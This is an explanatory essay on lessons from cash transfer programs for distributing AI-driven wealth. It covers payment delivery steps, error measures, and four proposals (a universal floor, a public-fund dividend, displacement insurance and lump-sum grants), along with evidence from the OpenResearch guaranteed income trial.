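# Lessons from cash transfer programs for paying out the gains from AI

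## Cash transfers, and how a payment reaches a person

A cash transfer is money that a government or charity gives people without asking for goods or work in return, such as a child allowance or a grant to a poor household. Campaigners, AI companies and some governments now propose cash transfers on a much larger scale, because they think AI may produce great wealth while taking over much of the work that people live on. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, describes one version for the Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity, in which a government taxes part of the productivity gains from AI and uses the proceeds to guarantee displaced workers a minimum income. Any version would need a way to get the money to people. Governments and charities have been doing that for decades, sometimes well and sometimes badly, so their programs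 offer lessons for paying out the gains from AI.

How much work AI has displaced so far is uncertain. Global call center employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (Revelio Labs, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Yet *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in the payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. Forecasts are higher, and they disagree. Goldman expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In August 2025 it estimated 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%. Economists surveyed between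 October 2025 and February 2026 gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that case, they expected the share of US adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with an 80% chance of a figure between 45.5% and 61% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

### The terms, and one claimant

A universal payment goes to everyone in a population, rich or poor. Its fullest form is a universal cash floor, a regular payment with no income test and no conditions, which campaigners usually call universal basic income. A targeted payment goes only to people who pass a test, such as having a low income or having lost work. The taxes that fund a universal payment blur this distinction. Suppose a government pays every adult $7,200 a year and raises a well-paid engineer's taxes by $10,000 to help fund it. She gets money every month but ends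 the year $2,800 worse off. Gentilini, Grosh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, a World Bank guide, call people like her net payers and point out that taxes can turn a universal payment into a targeted one.

The other terms describe how well a payment reaches the people it is meant for, and an invented case shows how they differ. Nadine answers phones at a call center. Her government runs displacement insurance, which pays workers who have lost jobs or wages, in this case because of AI. The program is meant to help people whom AI has left short of money. Under its written rule, anyone who was laid off because of AI and now earns less than $2,500 a month gets $600 a month.

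If the call center lays Nadine off and she claims and receives the money, she counts toward take-up, the share of people entitled to a payment who receive it. If she never hears of the scheme, or gives up halfway through the form, take-up falls and exclusion error, the share of intended recipients whom a program wrongly leaves out, rises. Suppose instead that Nadine was on a temporary contract and the company let it lapse. She has lost the same job to the same software, but she is not entitled to a payment because the rule covers only layoffs. Exclusion error still rises, but take-up does not change because it counts only people who are entitled. An agency can therefore report high take-up while missing many of the people its government set out to help.

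Inclusion error, by contrast, is the share of recipients who fall outside the group the government meant to help. Nadine's colleague Carl lost his job on the same day and lives comfortably on an inheritance, which the income test ignores. The agency follows its rules correctly when it pays him, but he still counts toward the inclusion error.

An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, even by honest mistake. If Nadine finds work at $3,200 a month and reports it at once, but the office takes two months to act, she receives two improper payments. If a clerk types $60 where the rule gives $600, that payment is improper too, although she is eligible and has gained nothing. Fraud is the narrower category of payments obtained by deliberate deception. If Nadine had hidden the new job, the same two payments would have been fraud. An official total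 of improper payments therefore doesn't show how much was fraud.

The three shares are easy to mix up because they have different denominators. Suppose the government means to help 1,000 people in another town, and its rule covers 900 of them and nobody else. The agency pays 720 of the 900. Because its records are slow, it also pays 80 people who have gone back to good jobs. Take-up is 720 of the 900 people covered, or 80%. Exclusion error is 280 of the 1,000 people the government means to help, or 28%. Inclusion error is 80 of the 800 people paid, or 10%.

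### The steps of a payment

Any payment needs a source of money, a rule on who qualifies, a list of those people, a check on their identity, a claim or automatic enrolment, a transfer, and a way to correct mistakes. If the five steps from the rule to the transfer each work for 97% of people, and the failures are independent, only about 86% get their money. In practice the failures probably cluster, because the same person may have no papers, no bank account and no way of hearing about the scheme. Fewer people would then miss out in total, but they would be the poorest.

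The money can come from taxes, from the returns on publicly owned assets, or from a donor, and payments are at risk when revenue falls or legislators spend the money on something else. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the economists' survey, cites an argument that existing tax systems tax wages while letting firms deduct spending on automation, which encourages firms to choose machines over workers and reduces the revenue from taxing wages. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found, in decades of data, that firms automate jobs mostly during downturns. If AI follows the same pattern, claims for displacement insurance will peak just as tax receipts fall.

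The rule on who qualifies for a universal cash floor can be as short as residence and perhaps a minimum age. Displacement insurance needs a definition of who has lost work to AI, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that nobody has a good one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed ones, mainly because firms had hired fewer people into the exposed jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, also because of slower hiring, though higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. A 23-year-old who never got a first job has no employer to name on a claim form and no final payslip to attach. Economists also have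 not settled whether AI kept such people out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026.

Relying on employers to say whether AI caused a job loss does not solve the problem. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by Lichtenberg. Some of that drop may be chance, because a few large companies can account for much of a month's total. But AI's real effect on work is unlikely to have shrunk thirtyfold in five months, so part of the drop probably reflects a change in the reasons companies chose to give. Under Nadine's scheme, her $600 would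 depend on the reason her employer gave. Requiring people to be unemployed instead would exclude those who move to lower-paid jobs. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, half of the call center workers who change jobs end up in other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

Once the rule is set, the agency needs a list of names and a way to pay each person on it. Countries with advanced tax systems already have much of this. Others can start from a social registry, a database of households that governments keep for welfare programs. Gentilini and colleagues reported that at least 60 low- and middle-income countries had one. According to figures from 2017, registries covered 75% or more of the population in Chile, the Dominican Republic, Pakistan and the Philippines, but less than 5% in Sierra Leone and Mali. Mureithi lists the Philippines among the countries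 exposed to AI through call centers and other outsourced office work, so its government would at least have a list to start from.

Even a long list of recipients can fail. Tax records and registries typically describe households, while a universal cash floor pays individuals, so someone has to split each household's entry. Entries also go out of date as people move, change banks, turn 18 and die. Deaths are a particular problem when people register once and are then paid electronically, because in many countries deaths routinely go unrecorded.

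An identity check stops one person from claiming twice and a stranger from claiming as Nadine. A check strict enough to stop thieves can also shut out honest people who lack the right papers. Banking regulations make this worse by requiring banks to confirm a customer's identity before opening an account. To reduce both fraud and exclusion, India built a new identity database, Aadhaar, which covered 1.2 billion people by the time of the World Bank guide. It also let banks confirm a new customer's identity electronically within minutes. The share of Indian adults with a bank account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017.

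Next, either the recipient or the agency has to act. Under a claim system, Nadine must learn that the payment exists, find the form and complete it. The effort this takes is called the administrative burden. Under automatic enrolment, the agency pays everyone on its list. That spares her the form, but anyone missing from the list gets nothing and may never know why. Gentilini and colleagues stress that even a universal payment can miss people. The poorest people tend to live far from offices, may not read or speak the official language, and may have little trust in the government. Door-to-door registration can reach them, but at great expense.

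Programs used to pay people in cash or by check at a local pay point. When the World Bank guide appeared, 43% of people who received government payments in low-income countries still got cash, while 39% got money in an account. Electronic payment is usually cheaper. Brazil cut its administrative costs from 15% to 3% of the money paid out when it switched. In Niger, mobile money also saved each recipient about three and a half hours of travel and waiting per payment. But electronic payment depends on things the agency doesn't control, such as electricity, phone coverage and banks willing to serve remote areas. Even in Kenya, which leads the world in paying by phone, the managers of one assistance scheme tried mobile money from 2010 to 2012, could not make it work over the network, and used debit cards instead.

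Each of these steps will go wrong for somebody, so Nadine needs a way to complain, appeal and collect what the agency owes her, and the agency needs a way to stop payments it should not make. Many countries have complaint systems for welfare payments, but Gentilini and colleagues describe them as underused, underperforming or both. They recommend several channels, some of them independent of the agency, such as an ombudsman. Even a low error rate matters in a large scheme, since a mistake in 1% of cases means 10 complaints among 1,000 people and 500,000 among 50 million.

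Corrections can also cause new errors. To catch payments to the dead, an agency might ask recipients to appear in person, say every five years for those under 65 and every year for those over 75. More frequent checks would stop more of these payments, but would also cut off more living people who missed the appointment because they were ill or never got the letter.

### Experiments and national programs

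Much of what economists know about cash transfers comes from experiments. Researchers choose a group of people, usually by lottery, give them money for a fixed time, and compare them with similar people who got little or none. One trial in rural Kenya runs for a decade. Because chance decides who gets the money, a later difference between the groups in work, spending or health very probably comes from the money. A national program is open to everyone who qualifies and has no set end. It usually provides weaker evidence of how money affects people because it has no comparison group, but it tests every step of the payment.

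Take-up is the clearest case, because an experiment of this kind can't measure how many people would claim the money without being contacted. Researchers find the participants, explain the offer and set up the payments, so nearly everyone they choose gets paid. A research assistant would phone Nadine, while a national program would leave her to find a web page on her own.

Fraud is also rare in a study that picks its own 1,000 participants, because thieves cannot apply and staff can check each person by hand. Once a government opens a website to claims from 50 million people, a method that fools the identity check once may work thousands of times, so people have more reason to look for one.

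Experiments also leave out the politics of a permanent program. A foundation or a one-off budget typically pays for an experiment, so taxes don't rise to fund it and no legislature has to renew it every year. Participants know that the money will stop, which may make them slower to quit a job or move house than they would be with a permanent income. The rest of the welfare system stays the same during an experiment, but Gentilini and colleagues expect that a national universal payment could affect unemployment insurance, severance pay and minimum wages.

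Researchers can avoid some of these limits by running an experiment inside a working program. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a trial that switched pension payments from cash handouts to smart cards with a biometric check cut leakage, the money lost on its way to recipients, by 47%. The pensions, the officials and the opportunities to steal already existed, so the trial tested theft and delivery under real conditions. It still cannot show whether voters would keep funding a new program.

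Advocates sometimes mix evidence from experiments with evidence from long-running programs. The article that Mureithi summarises cites both the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration, in California, and Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil fund against the claim that unconditional payments discourage work. The Stockton experiment paid selected residents for a limited time. Alaska has paid its residents since 1982, so its record also helps show whether people claim the money and whether politicians interfere with it. But Alaska is only one state. When Gentilini and colleagues wrote in 2020, no country had a national universal basic income in place, and most of the debate relied on inference from smaller schemes.

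## Four plans for paying out the gains from AI

Most proposals for paying out the gains from AI are versions of four plans. A universal cash floor would use taxes to pay everyone. A public-fund dividend would also pay everyone equally, but from the returns on publicly owned assets, in this case shares in AI companies. Displacement insurance would go only to workers who lose jobs or wages. Lump-sum grants would give each recipient one large payment, and their main advocates would start with the world's poorest people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, recommends a different mix of these plans for each level of unemployment.

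### A universal cash floor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a universal cash floor only if job loss turns out to be large and the demand for labor falls for good. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he expects that the US would then need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force." He names universal basic income as one way to provide it, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He argues that AI may substitute for human thinking more generally, and much faster, than any earlier technology. Growth would then come easily, and the hard problem would be sharing it. He thinks fast growth should supply the tax base.

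Until that happens he would rather slow the job losses, with tax breaks for firms that keep their staff and wage insurance for people who move to lower-paid work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company statement with the same title, ties each response to a level of unemployment. At about 5%, Anthropic would open existing capital accounts to more people and let the accounts, now limited to index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and add relief for basic needs. Basic income appears only at "unprecedented" unemployment, alongside public wealth funds and shared equity, and Anthropic says it is less certain what to do at that point. It has pledged $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship program.

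The weak point of this design is its trigger, the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If AI pushes people out of the labor force, as the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect under rapid progress, unemployment could stay moderate while many people lose their income. Anthropic says governments should also watch participation, wages and labor's share of national income, but it defines its three scenarios by the unemployment rate.

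Campaigners for basic income would start payments without waiting for a threshold. They argue that harm from AI will not fit the categories that welfare offices use. A translator whose clients have halved her rates still has work, and a man of 58 who stopped applying for jobs because nobody replied is not officially unemployed. They and a graduate who never found a first job might all fail a test for unemployment benefit, but a payment without a test cannot exclude them on those grounds.

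According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight 2026), some company leaders see basic income as a way to keep up demand and political stability. Elon Musk goes furthest, predicting that work will be optional within 20 years and that everyone will have a "universal high income." Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary whom Knight quotes, asks where the political will would come from, and thinks part of the answer is that AI companies need customers with money. I would not rely on that, because each company gains most if the others pay. Self-interest may lead executives to favor a tax on the whole industry, but it gives none of them much reason to start paying alone.

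The usual objection is that equal payments waste money on people who don't need it. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, the former White House adviser Gene Sperling objects to "thinly spreading payments to everyone." He puts the cost of Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend, the best-known recent American plan, at more than $3 trillion a year. The net cost would be lower because some recipients would return the money in tax, but how much lower depends on the taxes that come with the plan, which legislators would also have to pass. Advocates also say that a payment to everyone wins more voters. Sperling replies that extending benefits to the middle class would win much of the same support for less money.

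### A public-fund dividend

Under the second plan, people would get money because they own something. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. He argues that AI is a public resource because companies trained it on books, songs, computer code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced, mostly without payment. The bill's first finding is that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has described AI models as trained on humanity's collective knowledge.

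The bill would create a tax that companies can pay only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then own half of it, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the US think tank American Action Forum. The tax would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, the computing equipment inside them, large AI models or advanced robotics, so it would apply to chipmakers as well as AI laboratories. A company that also runs other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Each time a covered company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would owe the fund a matching number.

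In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that the fund would hold about $7 trillion at mid-2026 valuations. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. That is $86 a month, a seventh of the $600 in Nadine's scheme.

Even the $1,030 figure assumes that Congress would spend the whole payout on checks. The bill also lets Congress spend the money on health care, education, housing and the environment, and if half went to those uses, each person would get about $515. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the checks would shrink, because the payout depends on the fund's average value over a single year.

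The fund would also need cash. Shares produce cash when companies pay dividends or when the owner sells, but the bill doesn't require companies to pay dividends, and under it no payout can require a sale of shares. An AI company that reinvests everything it earns could add billions to the fund's value without giving it any cash to distribute. The fund's managers could use their votes to press for dividends, or perhaps choose to sell some shares, but the office assumes that they can turn 5% of the fund into cash every year.

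Congress would control the checks. The bill "authorizes" paying out the 5%, which in US budget law means that Congress may release the money but must pass another law to do so. Congress would also decide who is eligible and whether people must apply.

American Action Forum mainly objects to the government's role in the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and place directors on each company's board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests" of the company, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The think tank expects slower innovation and political favoritism, and it expects weaker competition because directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of rival firms. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate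 rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could also challenge the plan as unconstitutional, as reported in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

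Sanders would answer that control is part of the purpose. His office says the public must be able to slow AI down, and the votes would let it do so. But a commission that slowed the companies down would probably also shrink the fund and the checks. His claim about collective knowledge supports giving the public some share of AI's profits, but it doesn't show why that share should be half.

The bill had one sponsor in August and no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). In June, Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026), which improves its chances of a hearing. Sanders would have to introduce it again, since unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress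 meets in January. He will probably chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, but a tax bill goes to the Finance Committee, and President Trump could veto it. Sanders has promised to bring back a different bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A pause would probably reduce the value of the shares that would fund his payments to people.

He will have at least one ally in the Senate. James Talarico, a Democrat, put an AI dividend at the center of his campaign in Texas and won in November, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate seat there since 1988 (Cobler 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Under his plan, every American citizen would own a piece of the AI companies. "We want our royalty checks," he told a crowd in Arlington (Knight 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the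 Center*). A royalty is owed to whoever made the work, so on this view a rich writer has the same claim as a poor one, and the objection about wasting money on the rich is much weaker. Talarico would offer the dividend in addition to other help, including a higher minimum wage, universal child care and a larger child tax credit.

Altman, who had backed basic income and helped pay for an experiment on it, also came to favor shared ownership. In a May 2026 interview, Knight reports, he said that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and argued for public wealth funds or "universal basic compute," which would give people a stake in what AI produces. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest both in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pass its returns to households, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its portfolio would be broader than that of Sanders's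 fund, which would own stakes only in AI developers and their suppliers. The difference matters because nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go to the firms that build it or the firms that use it.

OpenAI would also give shares voluntarily. Altman raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, Quartz (2026) reported, and one possible vehicle is Trump Accounts, a program of investment accounts for children. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump supports a public stake but prefers "pre-distribution," which spreads assets in advance, to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The talks were still very preliminary in July 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Sanders's bill would create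 the same conflict on a larger scale. Another limit of a voluntary gift is that the donor chooses how much to give.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggests that the state speed up grid connections for AI data centers in Britain and, in exchange, take a share of the gains through a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. Companies building these centers need things that the state controls or influences, above all electricity. Microsoft has been offered grid connections as late as 2033, and 315 more data-center projects have applied to connect. Byrne also has a political reason, since in a May 2026 poll by King's College London, 65% of the British public thought the benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. His fund would be harder to attack as confiscation than Sanders's, because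 companies would get something in return. It would also probably be smaller, since the state can charge only what a faster connection is worth.

### Displacement insurance

A dividend pays the engineer and the call center worker alike. Displacement insurance would pay fewer people, so it could give each of them more from the same budget. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu designed a version with two tiers because nobody knows how much work AI will take over.

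Her first tier, AI Adjustment Insurance, would extend unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI and offer them retraining and wage insurance. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse job. If Nadine went from $3,400 a month at the call center to $2,400 in a shop, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $500 a month for a limited time. This would give her a reason to accept the job because, unlike ordinary unemployment benefits, it would help her after she started work.

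The second tier, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash from a tax on the digital sector. The dividend can stay small if AI causes only a short spell of unemployment, and the government can raise it into a full income guarantee if jobs become permanently scarce. Marinescu adds that research generally finds only limited effects of generous support on work, and that discouraging work matters less when jobs are scarce. This plan is practical because the government would already have a list of recipients and a way to pay them when the crisis came. Legislators would still have to vote for the increase, unless the original law made it automatic.

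Unemployment insurance needs repair in any case. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) notes that many freelancers and gig workers don't pay into it and can't expect benefits from it. The article proposes compulsory cover for all workers, with contractors contributing through their quarterly taxes, and higher contributions from companies that use more AI. The higher contributions would make companies that gain from automation pay some of its costs, but the article notes that they could also discourage smaller firms from adopting AI. They would apply to a hospital that uses AI to read more scans as well as to a company that uses it to cut staff.

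Two nonprofits, What We Will and the AI Commons Project, began a small version in 2026, paying $1,000 a month for a year to a first group of 25 to 50 workers. They call the program the AI Dividend, although it is closer to displacement insurance. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) noted that the program does not meet its definition of basic income. Each worker will receive $12,000, so the organizers' initial $300,000 covers 25 people and leaves nothing for running costs. They hope to distribute $3 million, enough for 250 people, with help from the big AI companies.

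The program counts people as hurt by AI if they have lost "pay, jobs, or opportunities" to it. That is much wider than a layoff rule and could include the translator and the graduate, but someone still has to judge whether AI was the cause. With 50 recipients, staff can consider each person's story. An agency with five million claims would need a written rule, and employers' stated reasons, which changed so much during 2026, would be a poor basis for one. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* describes "AI washing," in which a company that cuts staff for other reasons blames AI because shareholders like that explanation. Other employers have reason to deny that AI was the cause. Epic Games said it was not replacing workers with AI when it laid off more than 1,000 people.

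The best reply is to insure people against losing work for any reason. A worker whose factory closed needs the money as much as Nadine does, and the office would only have to check that the job was gone. Anthropic's proposal for responding to 10% unemployment goes some way toward this, because it builds mainly on ordinary unemployment insurance. But a scheme that pays people for losing a job leaves out those who never had one, and Marinescu's second tier would give them only the small universal payment unless the government raised it.

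### Lump-sum grants, with the poorest first

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, would instead begin with the world's poorest people. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, argued at an October 2025 panel that the debate about AI and income focuses far too much on rich countries. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and some of them have to choose between a second meal and medicine for a sick child. He cited economists' estimates that lifting everyone out of extreme poverty would cost less than $300 billion.

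Sanders's fund would pay out $350 billion a year to give each American about $1,030. By Allardice's figures, a smaller sum would end extreme poverty by giving 800 million people about $375 each. That sum is a little low, because estimates of this kind tend to leave out the cost of finding people and the money that never reaches them. The payments would also have to be repeated every year, unless the first one raised what people earned afterwards.

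Allardice said that in GiveDirectly's trial in Kenya, communities that received a large sum at once did better than those paid the same amount monthly over three years, because people invested the money in a business or education before daily expenses used it up. GiveDirectly has since moved toward large single grants. Caitlin Tulloch, who directs research there, said small regular payments are very good at helping people eat and see a doctor, while a large sum helps them build an income or move to where there is work.

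The journalist Kelsey Piper raised the hardest objection on the same panel. A grant that starts a business helps only if people still buy what the business sells. If AI takes over most productive work, the recipient has spent the grant and has no income. Allardice did not claim to have solved that problem. He thought mass job loss in rich countries was hard to forecast and extreme poverty was certain, and he preferred to work on the certain problem. That seems right for a farmer who will be buying seed and a roof next year whatever happens to office work in Chicago. It is a much weaker answer for a laid-off paralegal whose skills have lost their market value, so the case for lump sums does not carry over to rich countries without more evidence.

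Piper also saw a danger in regular payments. The US government had dismantled its foreign aid agency, USAID, earlier that year, and she feared a world in which most people depend on a payment that somebody can decide to end. Nobody can cancel a grant that the recipient has already spent, for example on a roof. Tulloch, who had lived through the cuts, thought a program was harder to cancel completely than it looks when both parties support it and many people have a say in it.

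No current proposal for a large AI fund would pay for such grants. Talarico's plan would pay citizens, and Sanders's would pay people in the United States. The panel considered having AI companies promise everyone a share of future revenue. Piper doubted that people would keep their shares, since a stranger could offer them five dollars for a piece of paper about a speculative future. Piper also said that banning sales would take away much of what makes a share property. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, added that nobody has a system for giving a share to every person in the world, and that national schemes are easier.

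### Jobs or control before cash

Sperling objects to the goal of these plans as well as their cost. He thinks people need meaningful work, and that adopting a universal payment means giving up on providing it while much useful work goes undone. He writes that eight million American students attend schools without a counselor, and that only about 1.5 million skilled support workers are available for the 8 to 16 million Americans with disabilities such as autism or Down syndrome. He would use the gains from AI to create millions of "double dignity jobs," which provide a decent living for the worker and care or a second chance for someone else.

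Sperling calculates that 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year. He adds $10,000 child payments for working families with young children, $10,000 wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people, and finds that the total would still be about $1 trillion less than the universal plans. The saving would be smaller if taxes took back part of the universal payment. The jobs would also produce something of value, which he says can later save public money on hospitals and prisons.

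The plan depends on people wanting the jobs and on humans still being the best at them. Low pay already drives about 40% of workers who support people with intellectual disabilities to leave within a year. Better wages would help, but not every displaced accountant would make a good carer. Sperling expects families to keep wanting a human coach or nurse even if a machine can imitate one, and he may be right for a long time. He does not assume that AI will end most human work. If it did, the jobs he proposes would in effect be a way of distributing income, which he might accept. His income floor is also only for people who work or contribute in some way, so somebody would have to decide what counts as contributing.

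Ava Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School, accepts in *Beyond Redistribution* that basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but she objects that technology leaders present automation as something that simply happens and offer cash afterwards. Executives decide what to automate. She argues that shops introduced self-checkout to cut labor costs by giving the work to customers, and that Amazon's choices about which warehouse tasks to automate reflect what its managers want to control. If the state promises to support whoever loses out, firms can automate more aggressively while a few owners keep the technology. Liu would give workers a say through unions, bargaining across whole industries and employee ownership, and would change the rules on data and intellectual property.

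At the October 2025 panel, Huang argued that workers have some leverage over governments because governments depend on them for tax revenue. People who live on a payment and whose labor nobody needs would have little leverage if the government cut it. She preferred to spread ownership of AI and the skills to use it before the gains arrive.

Sanders's bill would partly address this by giving a public commission half the votes in every large AI company. But the president would pick the seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and only one would represent labor, so Liu's workers would have little more say over their own warehouse than they do now. American Action Forum thinks the bill puts far too much power in one place. A fund that held nonvoting shares would avoid that objection, but it wouldn't give workers any more say.

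### Where the plans part

| | Who gets the money | Must they apply? | Where the money comes from | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal cash floor | Everyone | No, if the government has a complete list | Taxes, perhaps on AI companies or capital gains | The legislature |
| Public-fund dividend | Every resident or citizen | Not settled in Sanders's bill | Returns on company shares | Congress, each year, under Sanders's bill |
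| Displacement insurance | Workers who lose jobs or pay | Yes, with proof of the loss | Contributions, or taxes on AI use | The legislature, or a time limit |
| Lump-sum grant | The poorest people first | Usually not, if a charity finds them | Donors and aid budgets | The donor, until the money arrives |

The source of a plan's money affects both the size of its budget and whether the money is available when people need it most. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, profits at AI companies should rise as wages fall, so a fund that holds their shares would have more to pay out, while insurance funded by contributions from wages would have less. The fund loses this advantage if competition between AI companies drives prices down and the gains go to their customers, or if the stock market crashes at the same time as the layoffs. Taxes can follow the gains wherever they turn up, provided that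 legislators keep updating the tax law.

Ownership can also make a payment harder to stop, depending on who owns the shares. In the Sanders plan, the government owns them and Congress decides each year what the public gets, so the dividend could be as easy to cut as an ordinary welfare program. A capital account of the kind Anthropic suggests would belong to the person. Congress could stop adding money to it, but would find it much harder to take back what was there. However, the owner could lose that money by selling too early or by holding shares in companies that fail.

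## What the large cash experiments tested

Two trials most closely resemble the plans for paying out the gains from AI. OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group that Sam Altman helped to fund, tested payments of $1,000 a month in the United States. In rural Kenya, GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages payments for 12 years.

### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

Two nonprofits working with OpenResearch enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in the counties around Dallas and Chicago. Their household incomes could not exceed three times the federal poverty line and averaged about $29,900 a year. A lottery picked 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 formed the control group and got $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

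The findings on work come from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026). The researchers combined interviews with the payroll records that employers file with the states, and asked participants to use a phone app to log how they spent whole days. Even in the final round, 96% of participants were interviewed.

Recipients worked somewhat less. In the control group 63% had a job, and the payments lowered that share by 4.1 percentage points. Counting people without jobs, the average working week fell by 1.3 hours from about 30. Most of that drop came from people not having a job rather than from workers cutting their hours, which makes sense if employers set the shifts. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than they otherwise would have.

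The 4.1-point estimate is less certain than it looks, because interviews alone give a drop of 2.3 points and payroll records alone give 6.6. Payroll records miss a lot of freelance and gig work, so a recipient who left a shop to drive for a ride-hailing company would look jobless in them, but the team found no sign that people were making such moves. In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues estimated a drop of 2.0 points, and people still cite that smaller figure.

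Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026), in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, found that the income of other people in the household also fell, by about $1,700 a year. Partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job, though household members other than the recipient were more likely to take up education or training. Overall, each dollar of cash lowered the household's other income by about 28 cents. A recipient's household got $11,400 a year more in cash than a control household, and its total income was about $8,200 a year higher.

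Recipients spent longer out of work but did not find better jobs, although supporters of basic income often hope that a financial cushion will let people hold out for them. Their spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in pay, benefits, stability or treatment at work, and could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but did not start significantly more of them, and the businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block. They spent the freed time mainly on leisure, with no measurable rise in childcare, exercise or job hunting.

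Whether the drop in work counts against the payments depends on how much an hour off is worth. Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients showed they value time off highly by choosing it, and estimate that the lost work costs the government only about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid out. Gene Sperling, who wants to spend the gains from AI on jobs with a social purpose, could accept the same data and fairly point out that people did not use the time to care for others or retrain.

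*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' spending rose by at least $300 a month, mostly on housing, food and cars. Over 40% of the payment remained unexplained even after counting lost earnings, and the researchers think most of the gap is spending that people forgot to report. Eva Vivalt put the share spent on gambling, smoking and alcohol at perhaps 1% (University of Toronto, *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*). Savings rose a little, but so did debts, mainly car loans. After three years and $36,000 each, recipients had about the same net worth as the control group.

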